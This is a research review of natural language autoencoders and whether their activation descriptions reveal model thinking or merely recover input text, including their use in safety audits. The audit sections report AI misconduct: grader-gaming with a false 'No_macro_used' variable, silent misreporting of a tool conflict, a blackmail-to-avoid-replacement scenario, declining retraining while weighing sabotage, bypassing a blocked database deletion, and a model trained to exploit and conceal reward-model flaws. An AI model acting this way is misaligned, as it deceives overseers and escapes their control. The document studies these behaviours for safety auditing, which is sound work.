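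Sood's self-published study of two smaller NLAs, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, reaches a different conclusion. Sood asked the target survey questions with and without an influence, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C, and counted the target as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. A simple classifier that used the words in the NLA's descriptions predicted the target's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The AUC for predicting whether the influence had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60, no better than for a classifier that used the answer alone. This second AUC was 0.83 to 0.92 on a separate set of opinion questions, but that set has only 32 distinct claims, so its wording may have made the task easier.

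Linear probes on the same activations did better, reaching 0.86 for the statement about what most people chose. Sood concludes that the activations contained the information and the NLA's descriptions omitted it, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this. A target can count as swayed only if its answer matches the suggested option, so a reader who knows the answer and the suggestion can rule out many cases without knowing what caused the answer. The probe may have detected this match rather than the influence. The descriptions may also have contained both the answer and the suggestion, but a classifier that adds up separate words is poorly suited to detecting a match between them, much as a logistic decoder can't compute XOR.

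In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a broader version of the question by testing whether a predictor model could tell which edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the three activation-based tools they tested improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one caused the other.

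### How many guesses match a description

Hu and Greenblatt propose a measure of how much an NLA's description adds to the text. A language model reads the problem and writes N imitation descriptions without seeing the activation. The NLA's second model turns each imitation into an activation, and the experimenter keeps the imitation whose activation is closest to the real one. The measure is the smallest N at which the best imitation reconstructs the activation as well as the real description does.

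Counting guesses from a limited writer is more informative than asking whether the text is sufficient in principle, since with the target's weights it always is. If each guess independently has probability p of matching the real description, at least one of N guesses does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is small, N must be about 0.69/p for an even chance of a match, so a real description that almost no text-based guess could match would need a very large N.

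In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw ten example descriptions and then wrote imitations from the problem statements. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the NLA's description, but the best of ten did as well. Picking the best one requires the real activation, so the result does not depend on the text alone, but a choice among ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. On these problems, the text and that small amount of information were enough to match the NLA.

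The decoder may have read something from the target even when N is small. If the target and Sonnet solve a problem the same way, Sonnet can guess an intermediate value that the decoder did read. The reconstructions were also too inaccurate to distinguish different soup prices, so an imitation with the wrong numbers might have scored almost as well. More accurate NLAs would make the test more demanding.

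A large N could be misleading too. The reconstructing model learned from the NLA's own descriptions, so it may handle their style better than Sonnet's imitation of it. The NLA's two models might also have developed a code that uses odd wording to carry information a human reader would miss. Hu and Greenblatt suggest having a different model paraphrase the descriptions before reconstruction, which should remove such a code but keep the meaning. Researchers can't calculate N for ordinary activation oracles, because these have no second model to turn their answers back into activations.

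## What reconstruction scores and edited explanations show about natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders use a second model to turn each description of an activation back into an activation, so researchers can measure how close the result is to the original without knowing what the original means. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public introduction to the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. However, a description can meet this standard by paraphrasing the target model's input.

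### How an NLA is trained

Let h be the target's activation at layer l, z the decoder's description of it, and R(z) the activation that the second model, the reconstructor, produces from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models together to minimise the average squared distance between h and R(z):

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

The average covers activations from a large body of text and the descriptions the decoder might write for each. All activations are first scaled to length 1. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

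FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that output h̄ for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The decoder is a full copy of the target that receives the activation in place of one token's vector. The reconstructor is a copy of only the first l layers, the same layers that produced h. Its input is the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns the reconstructor's activation at the prompt's last token into an estimate of h.

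Training was unstable when the decoder and reconstructor started as exact copies of the target model. The decoder had never received a layer-l activation as input, so it wrote nonsense. To give both models a warm start, the researchers cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The decoder learned to produce Opus's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the answer. The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

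Opus received the text but not the activation. The warm start therefore trains the decoder to write what a thoughtful reader of the input would write, which is a form of input reconstruction.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses no summaries. The decoder writes descriptions and is rewarded more when they lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for departing from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The decoder could now learn to include information that was in none of the summaries, but only if it helped the reconstructor. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method that also combines a warm start with reinforcement learning.

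### A copied prompt would score perfectly

Suppose the decoder recovered the target's prompt x exactly and gave it as the description. A reconstructor that ran x through the target's first l layers would reproduce h exactly, for an FVE of 1, although neither model would have interpreted anything. The actual reconstructor reads the description inside another prompt, so it wouldn't automatically reproduce h, but training could bring it close.

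Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "input inversion". They note that full inversion is impossible in their setup because descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, though their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the input. They suggest that describing the target's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does within this limit, but accept that inversion could become a problem with more training.

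Limiting the description's length keeps it from copying the whole input, but it can still paraphrase the input. Because the reconstructor contains the layers that turned the original text into the activation, it can repeat some of the target model's computation. Given a summary of a couplet's first line, it might arrive at the rhyme "rabbit". The reconstructed activation would then contain the planned rhyme even though the rhyme wasn't in the description.

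The FVE also gives little weight to small but important details. If a model's belief that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance in its activations, omitting the belief from the description lowers the FVE by only about 0.01.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state and explaining what it does. The first part of their example description is that a state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second could be missing or false without changing the score. They acknowledge that such a clause can affect the reconstruction, but the score then depends on where the clause moves the vector, not on whether it is true.

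A true and a false description can even have the same squared error. The reconstructor minimizes squared error by outputting the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0). If the real activation is (1, 0), the first description is true and the second is false, but both give a squared error of 1.

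*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) addresses this limitation by modelling the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. The decoder then earns more reward when the real activation is likely under that distribution, which would favour the true description in the example. This wouldn't discourage paraphrasing the prompt, since a copy of the prompt would still identify the right activation.

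### An NLA trained on false descriptions

In 2026, researchers tested how much reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and changed only the summaries used in the warm start. For one NLA, they asked Claude to write false statements related to the text. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

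After the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 compared their claims with 1,000 new passages and judged whether each claim was plausible as a statement about its passage.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

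Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE between the two NLAs, but the one trained on false summaries still made plausible claims less than a tenth as often as the ordinary one. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate while improving its FVE.

One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. One test passage about exercise broke off mid-word at "exer". Both NLAs quoted "exer" and invented most of the other details. Another NLA, trained on only the part of each summary about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

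A separate analysis of the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, *some observations about nla explanations*, supports the same conclusion. The NLA's descriptions usually have three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Removing that paragraph increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together. Activations at whole words were also easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation, probably because a word carries more information about what the model is processing. Much of a high FVE may therefore come from recovering a small piece of the input.

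The false claims may also have helped reconstruction. If Claude's inventions varied with the text in a regular way, the reconstructor could have learned what each kind indicated. Other runs support the idea that training keeps whatever varies usefully with the activation, because training removed irrelevant statements much more effectively than false ones. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the descriptions within the first 100 of roughly 780 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into each summary, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps.

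These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for other details, yet its FVE was only 0.61. Scores for different target models aren't strictly comparable, but this is another sign that a higher FVE need not mean more accurate descriptions.

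The Qwen results are also evidence against the idea that these decoders simply paraphrase their inputs, because an accurate paraphrase would contain few false claims. The decoders seem to recover the general subject and the last token, then fill in the rest.

### Changing one claim at a time

Tests of individual claims suggest the same thing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* replaces one claim in a description with a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference when replaced.

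That figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score held up when the description was paraphrased and fell sharply when its content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the description's general meaning. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. Many of the specifics were probably absent from the activation, in which case the decoder made them up or inferred them.

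Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA to turn pairs of descriptions into activations and checked which was closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

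Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was thus more sensitive to wording than to a changed claim.

However, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true. If many of their details were false, as the other Qwen results suggest, some comparisons were between two false claims. This would push the success rate toward 50% even if the reconstructor could recognise true claims. The changed claims were all about the conversation's contents, so a reader with the transcript could check them directly, but Denamganaï did not run that comparison.

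### What counts as a confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in the Opus 4.6 NLA by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in each description and check them against the input. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

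They also looked for ways to tell which claims to trust. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. They also deleted one claim at a time and reconstructed the activation again. Deleting true claims generally worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were noisy, so they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

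None of these measurements can detect input reconstruction, because they check claims against the input text. A decoder that only paraphrased the prompt accurately would have a confabulation rate of zero. Its claims would also recur at nearby tokens, since those activations carry traces of the same earlier text. By contrast, a decoder that correctly reported a rhyme the target model had planned but not yet written would be making a claim the input doesn't support. The researchers say their results apply to claims about the input, not to claims about the model's thinking.

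Šekrst and Geld add that the deletion results are what we would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. A related falsehood brings the reconstruction closer to the right activation than an unrelated one does, and true claims are usually closest. The results therefore don't show that truth itself improves the reconstruction.

If better reconstruction reduced confabulation, confabulation should become less common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Chen found that unsupported details became more common under the same kind of training, even as descriptions became more useful for predicting the target's behaviour. Accuracy also declined in the Qwen experiment with ordinary summaries. The three studies used different target models and judging methods, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical, but none showed that better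 reconstruction reduced confabulation.

Changes to the method may limit unsupported or false claims. Chen's version limited the growth in unsupported details on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models while keeping the gains in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing also report extensions that reduce false claims. Some of these give the decoder activations from several layers and positions, which also makes the original text easier to recover. The reduction in false claims about the input could therefore come from better input reconstruction.

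### Paraphrasing the descriptions

Hu and Greenblatt raised the possibility that the two models use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for this by rewriting descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as expected, because compression removes information.

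Denamganaï got a similar result with Qwen. When a model that had not trained with the NLA rewrote a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with one of another conversation. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than a quarter as far, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest.

Private codes can arise in simpler settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, all five standard training runs of small NLAs on template-built scenes produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on this wording much less. The released NLAs show little sign of such a code, which is good evidence that their reconstructions depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions. But that meaning may just be a summary of the input, which would also survive paraphrasing.

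### Tests that a reader of the input could pass

To show that NLAs learn more than how to get a good reconstruction score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests of whether the NLAs' descriptions contained information that the activations probably encoded, such as user traits implied by the text. They tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Results improved during training, but sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus NLA's accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

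They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests, so they use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that NLAs provide information unavailable from the text. Rising scores are evidence that the descriptions became more informative, but the extra information could have come from recovering the input better.

A further experiment makes this possibility more plausible. The researchers turned the Opus NLA's decoder into an activation oracle by fine-tuning it on Pan and colleagues' questions. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens before an activation, then fine-tuned them on the same questions. On versions of the tests adapted for questions, these copies often did about as well as the oracles that started from an NLA. Both did better than Opus fine-tuned only on the questions.

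On a test about hints in a chain of thought, copies trained on two or three million examples of text recovery tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The later fine-tuning had not removed their tendency to reconstruct the input.

On harder tasks, such as the competition problems that models answered without written reasoning, NLA descriptions rarely explained coherently how the target model reached its answer.

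### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

Editing a description offers a different kind of evidence, because it tests whether a change in the text leads to a matching change in the target's behaviour. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the line break. They passed the original description z and the edited description z′ through the reconstructor and took the difference:

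Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then added this vector to the target's activation at the line break, with a coefficient α that set its strength:

h_steered = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At a steering strength of 0.5 or more, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, and the researchers describe the steering as successful about half the time. Some of the other completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

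Since "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line, the decoder didn't copy it from the input. It may have read the planned rhyme from the activation. But a decoder copied from Opus could also have recovered a line about someone grabbing a carrot and inferred "rabbit" from it. The edit helps by showing that changing this activation along a direction from rabbits to mice can change the rhyme several words later. This fits earlier evidence, from other methods, that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes at this point.

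However, Δ is computed only from the two descriptions and the reconstructor, so it would be the same if the decoder had guessed the rabbit instead of reading it from the activation h. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective vectors, but it is weaker evidence that the decoder described the original activation correctly.

The researchers acknowledge that the vector may also make words related to mice more likely, whether or not Opus had planned a rhyme. When they replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, Opus's behaviour didn't change. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The Opus NLA may have been reading the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread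 across several tokens.

### Changing a reward to a penalty

The second edit avoids putting the desired answer into the description. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers took five NLA descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed mentions of a reward for even numbers to a penalty. They averaged the resulting difference vectors and added the average to the activation at that token. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. This made Opus more likely to give an odd number than adding a random vector did, and Opus still always answered with a number.

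The simplest objection to the rabbit edit doesn't apply here, because changing "reward" to "penalty" doesn't name an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captures a belief Opus holds before it chooses its answer.

The random vector controls for a different problem. Opus gives odd numbers when the formula is absent, so any disturbance that damaged the reward information might also produce odd numbers. The result shows that adding a random vector doesn't have the same effect as the edit. But a random direction usually has little overlap with the directions that matter for a given decision, so a vector that erased the reward information without conveying a penalty could also have outperformed the random vector.

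A stricter control would use vectors from unrelated edits to the same descriptions, like the mismatched vectors that undercut Hu and Greenblatt's result on competition problems. Another useful test would remove the reward from the description without adding a penalty.

Even with these controls, an edited paraphrase of the input could produce the same effect. Let f(x) be the target's activation for the original prompt x, and f(x′) its activation for a prompt that penalises even numbers. If z is an accurate summary of x, and z′ an accurate summary of x′, a good reconstructor gives

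R(z′) − R(z) ≈ f(x′) − f(x)

Adding this difference to the activation is much like changing the prompt, so Opus might give an odd number for the same reason it would if the system prompt had actually mentioned a penalty. Šekrst and Geld make this argument and conclude that the edited state is causally connected to Opus's choice, but that it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output rather than a belief.

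Input reconstruction is especially plausible here because the prompt states the reward and the NLA reads the activation right after that statement. The result is also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that changing the size of the reward could greatly change how often Opus gave even numbers, and that the behaviour didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

A direct way to measure the decoder's contribution would be to have someone who sees only the prompt write the original and edited descriptions, then pass both through the same reconstructor. If the resulting vector steered Opus as well as the NLA's did, the edit's success would not be evidence that the decoder had read anything beyond the prompt.

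## Evidence from safety audits of deployed models

Before Anthropic releases a model, its researchers test it in simulated situations where it could do harm. Good behaviour in these tests is less reassuring if the model suspected it was in a simulation. The model may not write this suspicion down, so the researchers have used NLAs to look for it. Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was in a test, whereas an experimenter who plants a fact knows what the decoder should report.

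### Measuring unspoken suspicion

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses, excluding tool calls (commands to outside programs), and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model graded whether each description referred to an evaluation, and one that did was enough to count the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

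This agreement shows that the grader reads descriptions much as people do, not that the descriptions are true of Opus. Some descriptions counted as aware because they named the kind of text Opus was processing. Examples are "Consistent with swebench task format", for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems, and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", for a multilingual exam. A decoder copied from Opus could roughly recover such a question and recognise the benchmark on its own. Opus might also recognise the format without concluding anything about why someone is asking.

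The 50-token rule also magnifies rare errors. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly Opus believes it is in a test.

They made three comparisons in which Opus's suspicion should differ, and checked whether the measure followed:

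| Comparison | What differs | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | The whole transcript | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of coding sessions |
| Original and more realistic prompts | The user's messages, and therefore the replies | Equal or lower with realistic prompts on all 11 evaluations |
| Steering toward or away from the idea of a test | The activations, and possibly the replies | Higher or lower as expected on all six evaluations |

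On seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5%, Opus never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, but less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Evaluations and real use differ in content, so a decoder that recovered the content could tell them apart. The false alarms suggest that this happens. The 4% is two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were about designing evaluations. The subject of the text was apparently enough to make the NLA mention evaluations during real use.

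A reader with only the text can also make this distinction very well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute prompted the model to distinguish real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of it. Opus 5 was right for 95% of pairs, though it is a newer model and the transcripts were different.

The realism edits have the same weakness. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. A separate Claude grader often judged the rewritten prompts more realistic than the originals. If the edits make a reader less suspicious, we would expect the output of a decoder that recovers the prompts to express less suspicion too. Several of the differences in measured awareness were also within the noise.

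The researchers steered Opus's activations while leaving the evaluation prompt unchanged. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted it at every layer while Opus responded. A decoder that recovered only the evaluation prompt would give the same answer each time. The NLA measure instead moved in the expected direction, even on evaluations where Opus never wrote about a test. This is the best evidence of the three that the NLA responds to more than the evaluation's text.

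However, the NLA read activations from new replies that the steered model wrote, and steering at every layer also put the vector directly into the layer that the NLA reads. As with the pirate vector, a decoder that recovers text might therefore mention testing whether or not Opus suspected anything. The vector does seem to affect Opus itself, since subtracting it on three evaluations from an earlier audit also reduced how often Opus wrote about being in a test. These results show that the NLA can detect a signal related to suspicion, but not that it detects the suspicion Opus forms without steering.

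In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA-based measure found less awareness than Opus expressed in writing. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. This counts against both explanations, because an NLA that reliably recovered nearby text or reliably read the model's suspicion should have mentioned it.

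### Asking the model afterwards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report asking a text-only reader whether the same transcripts came from a test. They did have a model grade the transcripts for explicit statements of test awareness, but it didn't make its own guess about whether they came from a test.

They discuss asking Opus afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it hadn't combined while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons not to treat Opus's answer as what it believed at the time. But as a baseline, the question would have shown how much of the NLA's result the transcript's text could explain.

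Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes this comparison for a later model with two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This time, the researchers sampled 300 tokens per transcript and measured awareness as the share of descriptions that mentioned an evaluation. For the same transcripts, they computed probe scores and asked Mythos 5 to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the conversation was to be synthetic. Mythos 5 could reason before answering, which makes it a strong reader of the text, but it is not a purely text-only reader because it has the target's weights.

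All three measures separated audits from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another across transcripts. If the NLA had recovered the whole text and judged it the way Mythos 5 did, its results should have agreed more closely with the follow-up ratings, so it probably did not do this. But agreement would also be weak if the NLA recovered only fragments of the text or added claims of its own. Anthropic says the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

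The measures disagreed most informatively on audit scenarios built from real Claude Code sessions. The probes gave these scenarios about the same scores as genuine sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question both showed markedly more awareness. The NLA therefore agreed with the follow-up question, which relies on the text. Both may have detected a suspicion that the probes missed, or both may have responded to oddities in the transcripts.

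The researchers also had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, rate how suspicious each audit scenario was. More suspicious scenarios scored higher on every measure, which Anthropic takes as some evidence that the measures track something real. But Mythos Preview gave its ratings without seeing any activations, so we would also expect this correlation if the NLA's scores came from recovered text.

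### Russian replies, a wrong tool and a false flag

Individual cases can provide better evidence than these averages when the decoder's output includes something that the text would not suggest. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and Opus replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian. They also searched the descriptions from five such transcripts, each with a different reply language, for language names. The name of the reply language appeared well before the reply began, while the names of other foreign languages almost never did.

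The English text before the mention of vodka gave a reader little reason to think of Russian. The descriptions suggested that Opus was fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples.

This is the strongest of the cases, but the decoder could still have made the association itself. Anthropic's NLAs typically start from early post-training versions of Claude, so this one may have learned from the same faulty examples. If so, it could have recovered the English text and guessed Russian just as Opus did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, so a decoder that starts from a version without the faulty examples might settle the question. The Russian replies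 alone would have justified searching the training data for English prompts with non-English responses, but the descriptions narrowed the search to translated prompts.

In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

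A reader could infer much the same from the transcript by doing the sum, seeing that 491 is right, and guessing that Opus did the sum too. A decoder copied from Opus could do this as well. The timing of the deception claims doesn't help distinguish the explanations. The text contains no misreported result until Opus writes 491, so a decoder working from recovered text would also have had no reason to mention deception earlier.

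The better evidence comes from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem. Opus drew on both its own result and the tool's when it answered, but more strongly on its own. The graph supports the claim about early calculation without relying on the NLA. It does not show whether Opus meant to deceive the user.

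The last case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The NLA's explanation described reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's output contained none of this reasoning, but it did contain the false variable, whose most obvious purpose is to satisfy someone checking for macros. A suspicious reader could reach the same conclusion without any activations. The experiment with even numbers can't confirm what Mythos Preview was thinking, because it used Opus 4.6 and stated the reward in the prompt.

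### A broader study of grader awareness

Anthropic later studied the same behaviour across many coding tasks, using a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one. The NLA again described 50 tokens per transcript. If any description mentioned a grader, a second Claude model decided whether the transcript showed unspoken awareness and whether Mythos 5 was trying to exploit the grader. The second model also received a summary of the task and transcript, and the text around the tokens. The resulting counts therefore reflect both the NLA's descriptions and what a reader could infer from the text.

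Awareness was more common in tasks that Anthropic considered easier to exploit, and it increased over training. Even among these tasks, probes gave higher scores to the transcripts that the NLA-based method had flagged. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't rule out input reconstruction, because probes also respond to traces of the text.

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers steered Mythos 5 away from the idea of a grader. The model then did less of three things that graders seemed to reward: flagging minor choices as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell. As a control, the researchers used a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences about a train. The experiment is evidence that a representation of grading influences how the model presents its work. It doesn't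 show that any particular NLA description was accurate, because the steering vectors came from contrasting prompts and not from those descriptions.

### How system cards qualify the findings

NLAs are now part of routine safety audits. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator an NLA and a set of transcripts, most of them flagged by probes, and told it to look for conflicts between the model's internal representations and its stated reasoning. The researchers don't treat the NLA's descriptions as "reliable readouts of the model's internal thoughts". They think a description alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

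This is close to the distinction between extracting a concept and showing that the target uses it. But it still assumes that the target made the association, when the decoder might have made it. In one example, a writer furious about drafting errors told Mythos 5, "I wish you were real so I could physically shake you." The model's visible reasoning was sympathetic, while the NLA described the user as manipulative and abusive. Anthropic notes that no such words appeared in the conversation. But many readers would describe this user that way, so the absence of those words doesn't show that the decoder got them from the model's thoughts.

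The researchers make a similar point about another conversation, in which Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and the NLA described the model as weighing sabotage. They warn that because the conversation was already about the model's autonomy, the NLA might produce such associations even if the model had not adopted them.

Mythos 5 once abandoned a search after a single tool call, and the NLA's description included "token budget exhaustion / early termination", although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. According to a caption, the descriptions indicate that the model believed its budget was nearly exhausted, which goes further than the general warning allows. Simple paraphrase can't explain the description, because the text contradicts that belief, but a decoder that recovered only the early stop could have invented a common reason for it.

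The system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes the same kind of investigation, mostly on an early version of the model. Its findings section does not repeat the warning about hallucination. Anthropic reports one case in which the model tried to delete rows from a production database, was blocked, and used a workaround without asking the user. Just before this, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved, but the transcript contains no approval.

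Either the model held this false belief and the NLA read something that was not in the input, or the NLA confabulated. Checking the transcript can't tell us which is true, because both explanations predict the same false claim about it. Confabulation is a serious possibility, since NLAs often make false claims about their input even on ordinary text. A better test would be to steer against the representation of approval and see whether the model stops to ask.

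### An auditing game with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive they knew. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Haiku first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

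Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA. Without one, they succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. These included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a fixed set of features. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because they found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents discovered. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

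The NLA's training data didn't include the Oxford documents, but both of its models started as copies of the target, which had been trained on them. A decoder could therefore recover a recipe containing chocolate from the activation and draw on its own weights to call this a "known" flaw. The target had learned to conceal this knowledge, and training the copy to write descriptions may have weakened the concealment. The researchers interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the target's latent knowledge.

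Two details suggest that the activations mattered. The NLA's output included reward models most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had found related features. At a later layer, an NLA's output included individual biases but not reward models, and the earlier work had found no related features at that layer. If the decoder had relied only on recovered text and knowledge stored in its weights, the choice of layer should have mattered less. Running the same decoder on activations from the original Haiku, with the same prompts, would test this further. If the output still included the Oxford study, that knowledge would have come from the decoder's weights.

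An auditor may not mind which explanation is right, because either way the NLA has revealed something that training put into the suspect model's weights. But a copy of that model trained to comment on text could then produce the same result with less compute, and the baselines did not include one. The scoring may also have favoured the NLA, because the researchers extended an earlier rubric to credit internal evidence that the model labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias. An NLA description of this kind could therefore help a report win. The researchers did, however, adjust the rubric to match their own grades on 22 reports.

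### Decoders as a source of hypotheses

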